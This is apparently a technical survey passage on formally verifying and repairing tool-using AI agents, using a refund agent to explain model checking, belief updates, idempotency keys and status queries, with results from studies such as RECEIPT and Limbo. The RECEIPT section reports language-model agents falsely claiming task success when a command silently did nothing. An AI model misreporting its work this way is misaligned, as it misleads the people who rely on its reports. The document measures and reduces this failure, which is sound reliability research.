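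Choosing actions well is much harder than checking a system whose behaviour is fixed. According to Hu and colleagues, controlling a system so that a fault becomes diagnosable is EXPTIME-complete in the worst case, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time and no polynomial-time method exists. They also say that even polynomial-time tests become impractical for a system with many parts, because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of parts. Ten services with six states each have about 60 million combinations.

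The general problem is a game between the agent and an opponent whose moves it can't see. Reif (1984), in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, studied games in which parts of each position are private to one player. He constructed games that are as hard as any reasonable game of this kind, and proved that determining who wins them is complete for doubly exponential time. The number of positions grows exponentially with the number of hidden facts, and the number of belief sets, the sets of positions a player may think possible, grows exponentially with the number of positions. Ten hidden yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 positions and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible belief sets, a number with more than 300 digits.

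Planning is just as hard when the planner sees only part of the state. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Jussi Rintanen, 2004) shows that deciding whether a strong plan exists, meaning one that is certain to reach the goal, takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. *Strong Planning under Partial Observability* (Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, 2006) presents an algorithm that always terminates and finds a strong plan if there is one, so a failed search proves that there is none. To keep the search manageable, the algorithm stores large sets of states compactly as binary decision diagrams instead of listing them one by one. In the paper's tests it was often orders of magnitude faster than rival planners, which suggests that many practical problems are far easier than the worst case.

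Plans that may loop also raise the question of whether the agent has to know that it has succeeded. *Towards Strong Cyclic Planning under Partial Observability* (Bertoli, Cimatti and Pistore, 2006) distinguishes several kinds of solution by how much time may pass between reaching the goal and detecting it. Suppose the refund agent retries with the same key, and the service books the refund but every confirmation gets lost. The customer has the money after the first request, but the agent keeps retrying because it has no evidence of this. One company might accept that, while another might require the agent to find out within a minute so that it can close the case. The two companies need different definitions of success, because a policy that satisfies one may fail the other.

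The table compares the worst-case complexity of these decision problems. The last two rows show results from Bollig for formulas that combine time with statements about what an agent knows, such as "the agent always eventually knows that the refund was booked".

| Question | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Can a controller keep to a given rule using only what it observes? | Polynomial |
| Will an observer always recognise a hidden fault within some fixed number of steps? | Quadratic in the number of states |
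| The same question for a system with clocks | PSPACE-complete: all known methods take exponential time |
| Can a controller make the fault recognisable? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Does a winning policy exist for a game with hidden moves, given a compact description of it? | Complete for doubly exponential time |
| Does a formula about time and knowledge hold? | Decidable, but the cost exceeds any fixed tower of exponentials |
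| The same question for a system with clocks | Undecidable: no program can answer it in every case |

Opacity is undecidable for models with clocks, although a program can still decide whether an observer will recognise a fault within a given time. Agent designers can usually avoid the problems that take the most computation, because they rarely need the best possible policy for an arbitrary system. A person can often propose a sensible policy, such as waiting for 60 seconds, reading the list and then retrying. Once the policy is fixed, the agent has no choices left. If the policy needs only a limited memory, the designer can add that memory to the state and check the combined system with an ordinary model checker, without constructing belief sets.

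## Running the check: exhaustive search and probability calculation

To verify a safety property, a model checker lists every state the system can reach and tests each one. It starts with a queue that contains only the starting state. It repeatedly takes a state from the queue, finds every step the model allows from there, and adds any next state it hasn't found before, recording the step that led to it. If a state breaks the property, the checker traces the recorded steps back to the start and prints the run as a counterexample. If the queue empties before that happens, the search has proved that no reachable state breaks the property.

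The queue makes the checker examine every state one step from the start before any state two steps away, an order called breadth-first search. No bad state is closer to the start than the first one it finds, so the counterexample is as short as possible. A checker can save memory by following one path to its end before trying the next, but it may then return a long counterexample full of irrelevant steps.

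### The shortest runs to two refunds

For the refund agent, a state must include n, p and the agent's position in its policy. Under read-back then retry, the agent is at "start" before its first request, at "check" before it reads the list, at "retry" before its second request, and at "ended" after it finishes. The table lists each state at the point where the checker first finds it.

| Steps from the start | New states |
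|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) start |
| 1 | (1, 0) ended; (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) check |
| 2 | (0, 1) and (0, 0) retry |
| 3 | (1, 0) retry; (1, 1), (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, 0) ended |
| 4 | (2, 0) ended |

Six pairs and four positions make 24 combinations, of which the system can reach only 13. The customer has two refunds in the last of them, four steps from the start. Under blind retry, which skips the check, two steps are enough:

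(0, 0) → refund, timeout → (1, 0) → refund, "ok" → (2, 0)

Under read-back then retry, two different runs of four steps end in (2, 0):

(0, 0) → refund, timeout → (0, 1) → read-back, 0 → (0, 1) → refund, "ok" → (1, 1) → τ → (2, 0)

(0, 0) → refund, timeout → (0, 1) → read-back, 0 → (0, 1) → τ → (1, 0) → refund, "ok" → (2, 0)

The late refund commits after the retry in one run, and between the read-back and the retry in the other. A checker normally prints only one of these runs, so a designer who fixes that one has to run the check again. Suppose the payment service starts rejecting new requests for invoices that already have a refund, but doesn't apply this test to requests already in its queue. This rules out the run where the late refund commits before the retry, but the run where it commits after the retry still pays the customer twice.

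If both requests carry the same idempotency key, the search empties its queue without reaching a state where n is 2. This proves G(n ≤ 1) for this model under any pattern of timeouts and delays.

A liveness property such as F(n ≥ 1) needs a different search, because no single state can violate it. The checker looks for a run that ends without a refund or loops forever without one. Read-back then retry can end without a refund if the network loses both requests. An agent that keeps reading the list until a refund appears can loop forever in (0, 0).

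### State explosion

An agent that handles ten invoices at once, each in any of 13 states, has 13¹⁰ combined states, or about 138 billion. This growth is called state explosion, and it is the main limit on exhaustive search.

Some remedies for large models don't change the answer. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates two of them on First Orchard, a children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The model of the game has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions. The first remedy stores the transitions as a decision diagram, which needs only 946 nodes. The second merges states that behave identically, which removes 95% of the states.

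Abstraction goes further and leaves out detail. A careful designer makes sure that the smaller model still allows every run of the original, so that any proof about it also holds for the original. But the smaller model may also allow extra runs, which can cause false alarms. Suppose the designer of the refund model replaces p with a variable whose only values are "none in flight" and "some in flight". After a late commit, there may or may not be more requests in flight, so the smaller model has to allow both. A single request can then commit repeatedly, and the checker reports a double payment that the real service could never make.

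A designer can also check one invoice instead of ten. This is correct if the invoices don't affect one another, but the check will miss an agent that mistakes one customer's refund for another's.

Another remedy is to bound the length of the runs, but the search then misses any error that appears only in longer runs. A search limited to three steps finds no error in read-back then retry, because the shortest counterexample has four steps. When a policy always stops, the designer can avoid this problem by setting the bound to the length of the longest possible run, which here is five steps (three tool calls and two late commits).

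### RECEIPT: a verified protocol around an unverified model

RECEIPT is the most complete recent example of exhaustive search for language-model agents. It found that 18 of 156 commands reported success without acting when their input was closed. Yang and colleagues also found that seven of the eight harnesses they examined close the input when no terminal is attached.

RECEIPT keeps the input open and detects when a command is waiting for input. Ten times a second, it checks through the operating system what each part of the running program is doing. It reports a wait if the program has spent a full second reading from an input that only the agent can fill, while printing nothing and using almost no processor time. The agent then gets the program's name, its last line of output and a warning that any earlier effects are unverified.

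Open input creates a new danger in a terminal that stays open between commands. In one test, an agent ran a database migration script and had already queued its next command, `cd ..`, to change folders when the script stopped to ask whether it should rebuild the database. The ordinary harness typed `cd ..` as the answer, and the script rebuilt the database.

Preventing this requires rules about the order of events, which Yang and colleagues wrote as an automaton with two active parts. A sender types the agent's keystrokes, and an observer watches the program and may interrupt it. The state records whether a program is waiting for input, whether the agent has seen its question, which part holds a shared lock, the log E of reports issued, and the number c of reports that the agent has read. The sender may deliver a keystroke only if

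c = |E| and (a program is waiting → the agent has seen its question)

Otherwise it holds the keystroke back. In the migration test, RECEIPT held `cd ..` and showed the agent the question, and the agent answered "n". The observer doesn't interrupt while more input is scheduled, and immediately before sending the signal, it checks that the program is still waiting.

Yang and colleagues checked seven properties of this automaton. Four of them are:

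- No input reaches a program whose question the agent hasn't seen.
- No interruption cuts off input that is scheduled but not yet delivered.
- No outdated input reaches the command line after an interruption.
- No report describes a program as waiting when it has already exited.

The other three concern the order in which the agent reads reports. TLC, a model checker for TLA+, explored every possible ordering of the modelled steps, which gave 499 states. Five of the seven properties failed without the protocol's rules, and none failed with them. A second checker gave the same results in every configuration. Because a protocol that blocked everything would also have passed, Yang and colleagues confirmed that the agent could still answer a program, that the observer could still interrupt one, and that a new command could still follow a report.

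A separate, smaller model covers two rules that the main model leaves out. One is that if a program asks another question, the observer must not interrupt the program until the agent has read about the question. Both rules held in all 114 reachable states.

#### What the proof covers

These results hold for every run of the models, but the models are simplified. In them, each command starts with one program already waiting, and the observer's last check and its signal happen in a single step. On a real computer, a program can exit between the check and the signal, and exploring more states of these models would not show what happens then.

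Tests on real processes, including eight cases in which a program exits at an awkward moment, provide some evidence about such gaps. These tests reproduced four of the seven forbidden orders of events. For the other three, Yang and colleagues have 13 passing test cases but have not shown that the fault occurs without the rule.

The detector has been tested but not proved correct. In tests it reported 102 of 120 waits and raised no false alarms on 119 commands that weren't waiting for the agent. Fifteen of the 18 misses did no harm because those commands didn't actually wait when RECEIPT launched them. The other three were npm commands that draw a moving spinner while they wait, so their output never stops.

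The effect on agents was also measured, with five language models each attempting 15 tasks three times. In every task, a question came before the requested action. The agents wrongly claimed success in 34 of 225 runs with closed input and 9 of 225 with RECEIPT, while correct completions rose from 153 to 176. A version that interrupted waiting programs but gave only a one-line notice had 20 false successes, so the full report accounts for a little under half of the reduction.

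This result is hard to credit to the model checking, because the harness in that experiment launches each command separately and types no queued keystrokes into a running program. The verified order of events matters in the other harness tested, Terminus 2, which keeps one terminal open. There the agent completed 17 of 25 tasks without RECEIPT and all 25 with it. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since the comparison used a single language model and one run per task.

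Nine false successes remain because a protocol can present the agent with the question but can't ensure that it answers correctly. Llama-3.3-70B, one of three further models that Yang and colleagues ran only for their rankings, had more false successes under RECEIPT (7) than with a plain terminal (4). All the models were fairly old open ones, and current models may make fewer such mistakes.

### Markov chains, decision processes and hidden states

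An exhaustive search treats a one-in-a-million run like any other. To find out how likely a double refund is, the designer needs a model with probabilities, and there are three common types.

The simplest model is the Markov chain, which the refund agent becomes once its policy is fixed. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent first picks an action, and the action and the current state together determine the probability of each next state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a rule that gives each state an observation. The agent sees only the observation, so its policy can depend only on its past observations and actions.

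PRISM and Storm are model checkers for such models, and Storm can read models written in PRISM's language. For a Markov chain, they compute the probability of reaching a given set of states. For an MDP, they compute the highest or lowest probability that any policy can achieve. For the highest, they solve

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

where V(s) is the best chance of reaching the goal from state s, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. V is 1 in goal states and 0 where the goal is out of reach. A standard method starts with rough values and applies the equation repeatedly until they stop changing.

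Volk and colleagues compute a best winning chance of 0.6314 for First Orchard, along with the strategy that achieves it. By default, Storm stops once its estimated error falls to about one part in a million. With the precision loosened to 0.1, it returned 0.5815. The precision setting matters when a result is close to the requirement, such as a policy that scores 0.9888 when 0.99 is required.

Storm also accepts ranges of probabilities. Volk and colleagues let the chance of each die face vary by 1/36 around 1/6. The best winning chance was then 0.4315 if the die always favoured the raven and 0.7961 if it favoured the players. This uncertainty about the die affected the result far more than the players' choices did.

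### Putting probabilities on the belief set

After a timeout, the refund could be booked, in flight or lost. The probabilities follow from the outcome rates used earlier, in which 5% of all calls lose the response, 1% are late and 4% lose the request. Dividing by the 10% of calls that time out gives

- 0.5 that the service has booked the refund
- 0.1 that the request is in flight
- 0.4 that the request got lost.

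If the agent then reads an empty list, it can rule out the first possibility. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 changes in flight from 0.1 to 0.2 and lost from 0.4 to 0.8.

Whether to retry now depends on how bad each mistake is. Since the service eventually books 96% of requests, a retry prevents a missing refund with probability 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.768 and causes a double refund with probability 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.192. A retry is worth sending only if a double refund is less than 0.768 / 0.192 = 4 times as bad as a missing one. The 0.96 cancels out, so this limit is the ratio of lost requests to late ones.

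Suppose a missing refund costs the company $10 in staff time, because the customer complains and a person makes the payment. If the company never recovers a double refund, the agent should retry a $30 refund and hand a $200 one to a person. Without the read-back, a retry would be worthwhile only if a double refund cost less than two-thirds as much as a missing one, because the first refund is more likely than not to have arrived or be on its way.

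These figures assume that a late request always commits after the agent's last step, so reading the list again tells the agent nothing new. If late requests can arrive while the agent is still working, a second look helps. The general calculation has two steps, prediction and correction:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a changes the state from s to s′, and Z(o | s′, a) is the chance of observation o in the new state after that action. The sum gives the probability of each new state before the observation, and multiplying by Z adjusts it for what the agent saw. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

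Suppose a request in flight has an even chance of committing between one read-back and the next. The prediction step then splits the 0.2 probability that the request is in flight into 0.1 booked and 0.1 still in flight, while the probability that it was lost stays at 0.8. If the second list is also empty, the correction step rules out the booked case, leaving a probability of 1/9 that the request is in flight and 8/9 that it was lost. A retry is now worthwhile if a double refund is less than eight times as bad as a missing one. An agent that reads the list twice before retrying has a 0.9936 probability of ending with exactly one refund, which meets the 0.99 requirement.

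The prediction step is easy to leave out by mistake. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) report in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier published version of their algorithm omitted it. Without this step, the probabilities for the refund agent would stay at 0.2 and 0.8 however often the list came back empty. If the late refund did appear on the list, the calculation would give that observation a probability of zero.

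### A policy that sees too much

In the original model, a late request never arrives while the agent is working. The agent has one retry and no key, and the company wants exactly one refund with probability at least 0.99. An ordinary MDP checker reports that some policy can achieve this and gives a best probability of 0.9984.

The policy that produces that number sends a second request if the first got lost and does nothing if the first is in flight. No real agent can follow this policy, because doing so requires seeing p. An MDP checker's search includes it because the checker searches over all policies that depend on the state, and p is part of the state.

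The table shows the best chance of ending with exactly one refund at each point in the run, for both types of policy.

| Point in the run | Policy that sees the state | Policy that sees only responses |
|---|---|---|
| After an empty read-back | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.968 | 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.776 |
| After the timeout | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.968 = 0.984 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.776 = 0.888 |
| At the start | 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.984 = 0.9984 | 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.888 = 0.9888 |

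After an empty read-back, the agent that sees only responses has to treat both cases alike. Retrying succeeds with probability 0.776, while stopping succeeds only if the first request is still on its way, which has probability 0.2. After the timeout, the agent's best choice is to read the list, since resending immediately succeeds with probability 0.408 and stopping with probability 0.6. Its highest overall probability of success is 0.9888, which does not meet the requirement.

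In the original version of First Orchard, the trap makes no difference, because a player who can't see the trees can still keep count of the fruit. Volk and colleagues then changed the game so that someone steals a random amount of fruit before it starts. The best winning chance was 0.66574 for a player who could see the trees and 0.65986 for one who couldn't. This gap is easy to overlook, but only the player who could see the trees would meet a requirement of 0.66.

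The error is dangerous only when the designer asks what the best policy can do. If a property holds for every policy that sees the state, it also holds for every policy that sees less, so a worst-case answer from an MDP checker is safe, though perhaps too pessimistic. The problem also disappears once the designer has fixed a policy that uses only tool responses, because the model is then a Markov chain with no choices left.

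### What no tool can decide

With one retry, finding the refund agent's best policy takes a few lines of arithmetic. Without a limit on the number of steps, no program can determine in every case whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold, as Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that this holds even for an agent that observes nothing. Planning with observations includes that case, so it is undecidable too.

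By contrast, when the agent can see the state and the model lists its states one by one, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, as *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes. The difference comes from combining hidden states with probabilities. A finite system has finitely many belief sets, so a program can eventually work through them all. But it can have infinitely many beliefs with probabilities, and a longer plan may always bring the chance of success a little closer to the threshold.

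Restricting the agent's memory makes some of these questions decidable. According to *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024), it is NP-complete to decide whether policies with a small memory can bring the chance of reaching a goal as close to 1 as desired. A program can always solve an NP-complete problem eventually, but it may take a very long time.

For policies without such a limit, Storm computes a lower and an upper bound. It treats each belief as a state of a new, fully visible MDP, explores part of that MDP, and bounds the rest. For the refund agent, suppose Storm stops exploring at the timeout. It can get a lower bound of 0.96 by assuming that the agent follows a simple policy from there on, such as doing nothing, and an upper bound of 0.9984 by assuming that the agent sees the state from there on.

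These two bounds are enough to show that the policy meets a requirement of 0.95 and fails one of 0.999, but not to decide 0.99. Exploring the read-back and the retry brings both bounds to 0.9888, which falls short of 0.99. On harder models, the search may run out of time or memory before the gap closes. The result is then "unknown", and a designer should treat it as a failure to verify the policy.

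### Checking a language model's own choices

So far, a person has written the policy. Gross and colleagues instead let a language model choose the action in each state and gave Storm the resulting Markov chain. They write the policy as

π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

where I turns the state into a prompt, f is the language model, and O extracts an action from its answer. The verdict applies to all three together. In one task, a taxi had to avoid running out of fuel, and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B had a zero chance of doing so. But two of its answers were unusable and O replaced them with a default action, in a run with only six reachable states. Three of the other four models ran out of fuel with certainty.

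Conventionally trained policies did much better than the language models. On the frozen lake, four of the five language models almost always fell in, while one of these policies fell in with probability 0.18. Gross and colleagues wanted to show that the method works, so the scores of their small models don't indicate how well current systems would do. The running time is a more lasting problem. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before each move, took more than four hours to answer for the 17 states of the frozen lake.

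The method requires a memoryless policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. This seriously restricts the refund agent. If the prompt contains only the latest response, the agent sees "timeout" after its first request and again after its second, so it must either never retry or keep retrying for as long as the timeouts continue.

Using the whole log as the state avoids this. A refund call has two possible responses and a read-back has three (0, 1 or 2 refunds), so checking an agent that makes at most five calls takes at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 prompts, one for each possible log. That takes little compute, but for twenty calls the limit is about 1.7 billion prompts.

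Fixing the random seed makes each prompt produce a single answer, but a deployed language model usually picks its words at random. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes LLMCHECKER, a tool that models this randomness directly. Each state is a piece of text, and each step adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. A language model has thousands of tokens to choose from at every step, so the tool follows only the most likely ones, for instance until they cover 90% of the probability or there are three of them. It sends all the others to a single end state.

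This makes the chain small enough for Storm, but the answer applies only to the text the tool explored. If the chosen tokens cover exactly 90% of the probability at each step, five steps leave 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, unexplored. If Storm then finds a 2% chance of a forbidden sentence, the true chance could be anywhere from 2% to 43%. The unexplored share may be far smaller for predictable text, such as the fixed format of a tool call.

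#### Giving the language model a belief instead of a log

In the Belief-State Engine, a separate program holds the POMDP and updates the probability of each hidden state after every action. The language model receives these probabilities, called the belief, and a fixed description of the task, but not the log. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the model's choices depend on the past only through the belief, so two logs that imply the same belief lead to the same choices, apart from random variation. This guarantee no longer holds if the model also sees the raw log.

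The paper says that the combination inherits the optimality guarantees of classical POMDP theory, which is easy to misread as a claim that the language model's policy is good. The theorem establishes only that the model's choices form a legitimate policy over beliefs, which one can evaluate in the usual way. A language model that ignored the belief and always chose the same action would satisfy the theorem too.

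The main test used the Tiger problem, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Opening a door after a single reading loses 6.5 points on average, while opening one after two readings that agree gains about 6.7. GPT-4o with the engine usually listened again before choosing, and opened the safe door in 38 of 40 runs. With only the latest reading, or with a belief it kept in its own words, it opened a door immediately and chose the safe one in 32 of 40 runs.

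The evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes six rival methods and ten variations, but Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only two rivals and three variations because of cost, as they state in the results. In a repeat test of 25 runs, the standard engine succeeded 84% of the time, close to its rivals' 80%. On a second task, a simulated network attack, the language model that kept its belief in words had the highest average score, although the differences could be due to chance.

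The condition about the log is hard for the refund agent to meet, because the agent has to read the customer's messages to do its job. The condition may also be unnecessary. Once a program has calculated that a request is in flight with probability 0.2 and lost with probability 0.8, it can decide whether to retry without calling a language model. It compares the ratio of the two probabilities with how bad it would be to retry a request that is still in flight, relative to not retrying one that was lost.

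## Making retries safe when the check fails

The read-back-then-retry policy failed its check because a late request can commit after the agent reads the list. The designer can respond by changing the policy or what the payment service offers.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes three mistakes an agent can make when it doesn't know whether a payment went through. It can send the request again and pay twice, carry on as if the payment had happened when it hadn't, or try to reverse a payment that never happened. An agent that waits avoids all three mistakes but doesn't finish its task.

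Five repairs can help, listed here roughly in order of how much they require from other systems or people. A read-back needs only a query tool. Waiting needs a known limit on delays. An idempotency key needs a service that stores keys, and a status query needs one that tracks every request. Escalation needs a person who can find out what happened.

### The two generals problem

Jim Gray described the underlying difficulty in *Notes on Data Base Operating Systems* (1978). Two generals will lose unless they attack together, and they can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. Suppose some exchange of messages guaranteed a joint attack, and take the shortest one that does. The sender of its last message gets no reply and so attacks whether or not the message arrives. The recipient must then attack without it too. The exchange therefore works without its last message,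 which contradicts its being the shortest, so no exchange can guarantee a joint attack.

A refund needs less coordination than a joint attack. It has to happen exactly once, but the agent and the service don't have to act at the same moment or know what the other knows. The standard solution is at-least-once delivery with deduplication. The sender repeats a message until it gets an acknowledgement, and the receiver records which messages it has processed and ignores repeats. An agent can resend requests on its own, but it depends on the service to ignore the duplicates.

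### Why checking is not enough and keys are

Li lists five things a service may have done with a request: nothing, all of it, all of it but only later, part of it, or all of it twice. He then proves two propositions about how an agent can recover.

The impossibility result concerns a write that has no idempotency key and takes effect again each time it is repeated. Suppose the request times out at time t₀ and reads may be out of date by up to λ. The service may never execute the request, or it may execute it late, at t₀ + δ. If a policy depends only on what the agent observes and always completes the task within time T when the request is lost, then it produces a duplicate when the request is late, for every δ > T + λ.

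The proof adds a deadline, t₀ + T, to the belief-set argument. If the original request was lost, only a second one can complete the task, so the policy must send one by the deadline. Until then, every read returns the same result whether the original was lost or is merely late. The policy therefore also sends a second request when the original is late, and the original commits afterwards.

There are two ways to make the retry safe. One is to limit δ, and the other is to give the agent an observation that differs between the two worlds before the late request commits. A service that reports its pending requests can provide that observation, but a list of completed refunds can't.

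Li's other proposition is that idempotency keys are enough if the service executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The policy "resend with the same key until an acknowledgement arrives" is then exactly-once in all five cases. At most one copy of the request takes effect because every copy carries the same key, including any still in flight or duplicated by the network. Under the fairness assumption, at least one does take effect because the agent stops only after an acknowledgement.

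### The Limbo experiments

Li's test environment, Limbo, simulates six services for payments, social media posts, support tickets, email, database rows and software deployment. Agents carry out twelve kinds of office task, such as charging several customers and notifying the finance team. Each task description ends with an instruction that every action happen exactly once. Limbo attaches a fault to one chosen call, so every model faces the same fault at the same point. Its twelve fault modes include timeouts, misleading server errors, half-finished batches and double deliveries, as well as ordinary problems such as rate limits.

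Agents can also wait in simulated time or ask an operator for help. A grading program counts effects in the services' own ledger, including duplicates the agent later undoes. The 25,930 runs used a minimal harness and three production harnesses.

The table shows how often the agents produced duplicates with the minimal harness. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the tests.

| Fault | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
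|---|---|---|
| Timeout, response lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error, although the write took effect | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout, late commit | 56% | 70–71% |
| Double delivery | 74% | 75% |

A better language model helps much more when the agent can check what happened than when it can't. Li also estimated how much each factor contributes to the differences in duplicates that his statistical model explains. For faults that an immediate read-back resolves, the choice of language model accounts for 53% and the services' interfaces for 30%. For late commits and double deliveries, the language model accounts for 8% and the interfaces for 81%. The harness made almost no difference in either case.

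Some of the strong models' success comes from the instruction to act exactly once. When Li removed it, the duplicate rate across six models rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a read-back resolves. Among the weaker models, it rose from 29% to 51%.

### Read-back

If a response is lost, the agent can read back the state to see whether the call worked before retrying. A read-back also makes it safe to retry a partly executed batch if the agent resends only the missing items. If the request itself seems to have been lost, retrying is safe only if the agent can rule out the original arriving late. A read-back doesn't protect against double delivery, because the agent has no reason to check.

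Mansoor and colleagues put the read-back into a wrapper around the tool, so that it no longer depends on the language model remembering to check. Their procedure is:

1. Send the action with an idempotency key.
2. If the response is a clear success or a clear failure, return it and stop.
3. If the response is ambiguous, wait briefly and run a verifier, which is a read-only query that tests whether the intended result is in place.
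4. If the result is there, return success. If it isn't, send the action again with the same key. If the verifier can't tell, try again, up to a set limit.

The verifier has to test the whole result, because one that only checks whether an invoice row exists would pass a row with the wrong amount.

The wrapper computes the key from the agent's name, the type of action, its contents and the current time period. If it recomputes the key for a refund retry after the period ends, the retry gets a new key and the service may pay the refund twice. If a customer is owed two identical refunds in one period, both get the same key and the service pays only one. It's safer to create a key once for each intended refund and store it for retries.

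In simulated tests with frequent faults, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on a task that activates a customer's account, and from 76% to 20% on a task that records an invoice. The comparison favors the wrapper because the unwrapped agent was instructed to retry without checking and to omit keys. The tests used one language model, Gemini Flash-Lite, with 25 runs per setting. According to the paper's summary, the reduction was significant in every setting, but the p-values in its table are just above 0.05 for the customer task at low and medium fault rates.

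A separate test compared the full wrapper with a version that checks but never retries:

| Version | Task success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if the result is missing | about 72% | about 28% |

The version without retries did at least as well as the full wrapper. The difference may well be due to chance, since the test covered one task at one fault rate. Still, the test gives no evidence that retrying after a negative check is worth the risk.

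#### When a read-back does harm

In Limbo, the strongest models duplicated 28% of writes that had no key but an up-to-date read-back, and 31% of those whose read-back lagged. They duplicated only 13% of writes with no read-back. These figures cover faults in which the write took effect at some point, including late commits.

When the agents had no way to check whether a call had worked, they asked the operator in 87% of runs. Agents that could read back the result nearly always did so, found no sign of the call and trusted that enough to retry. Retrying was unsafe because the read-back can't show requests that are still pending.

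This comparison is limited because only one of the simulated services lacks a read-back, so the 13% depends on a single tool. The operator also always tells the truth, which makes asking for help look better than it might in a real company. The result supports giving agents more informative queries, and perhaps stating the limits of the existing ones. When Li removed all mention of delays from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in 216 matched runs.

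### Waiting for a known limit

An agent that knows a request can be delayed by at most Δ waits until t₀ + Δ + λ before reading the list, as in the 60-second example. Waiting handles lost requests, lost responses and late commits, but not double deliveries.

Agents left to themselves started timing their wait too early. In Limbo, 123 agents waited at least a minute after a late-commit fault before resending, and all of them produced duplicates. Nearly all were using lagging queries, and they waited out the documented lag, counting from the error. But the lag starts when the request commits, and the agents didn't know when that would be.

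Li therefore tested wrappers that enforce a fixed wait. Late requests always committed after 90 seconds in one version of the test, and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in the other. The four models tested gave the following results.

| Repair | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Exactly-once success, variable delay | Simulated minutes per run, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 34% | 2.8 |
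| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write, plus a guard | 93% | 94% | 1.5 |

If the limit is short and known, waiting works slightly better than keys did when these agents used them. It works badly when delays are long-tailed. A one-hour wait was long enough for 82% of the delays, and in the rest, every agent that resent its request produced a duplicate. Li chose the range of delays himself, so the percentages could be quite different for a real service. He also added this experiment after setting his original plan and labels it exploratory.

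### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key makes retries safe despite lost requests, lost responses, late commits and double deliveries. It also handles partial execution if the service can resume a batch under the same key.

Only two of Limbo's eleven repeat-sensitive writes originally accepted an idempotency key. When Li added a key parameter to the other nine and changed nothing else, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Late-commit duplicates fell from 61% to 9%, and double-delivery duplicates from 74% to 7%. Agents attached a key in 98% of runs without a wrapper forcing them to. Adding a guard that attaches missing keys eliminated double-delivery duplicates and raised exactly-once success to 99%.

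The remaining late-commit duplicates came from missing or changed keys. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the agent had sent its first request without a key, and 68% produced duplicates. In two more, the agent invented a new key, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. A harness can prevent these duplicates by assigning one key to each intended action and overwriting whatever key the model supplies on a retry.

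Client software can also retry automatically, before any error reaches the language model. In Limbo, these retries lowered exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because every lost response led to a duplicate. They would be harmless if they used a fixed key.

Services usually delete old keys after a while, so delays again need a limit. If the payment service keeps keys for 24 hours and the original request spends 25 hours in a queue, the service may no longer detect that the request is a repeat. The service should either keep each key for longer than any request can be delayed or refuse requests above a certain age. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a key's expiry time as part of the information a recovery program must have. The program cannot rely on an expired key to justify a retry.

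Most agents have no standard way to find out whether a tool accepts keys. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that servers offer through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol has a label for tools that are safe to repeat, but none that identifies a key or a status query. A tool can describe its key in its documentation, but each agent has to interpret that description.

### Status queries

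A status query shows whether a particular request is done, pending or failed for good, whereas a list of refunds shows only the ones that are done. The agent can therefore avoid a duplicate after a late commit by waiting while the request is pending and resending it only if it has failed for good.

Limbo includes an idealised version of this repair, a wrapper that can detect requests in flight and blocks any retry of a request that will still commit. It reached 99% exactly-once success under the variable delay, at 19.5 simulated minutes per run, and 87% across the main set of faults. Almost all of its remaining duplicates were double deliveries of writes without keys, which no program on the agent's side can prevent.

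Real status queries have gaps that this one doesn't. Some services return a reference number that the agent can use later to check the status. Trofimov and Novikov point out that this response can get lost too, leaving the agent with an unknown outcome and no number to ask about. The agent can avoid this problem by choosing an identifier itself before sending the request. But if the service replies that it doesn't recognise the identifier, the request may still be on its way. The agent can then safely retry only if the service also guarantees that it will reject the original request if it arrives later.

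### Escalation

A person can resolve cases that the agent can't if they have better information. Limbo's operator sees the true outcome of every failed write and answers after 15 simulated minutes. But a real employee who opens the same refund list as the agent will know no more than the agent. Escalation, like a read-back, misses double delivery.

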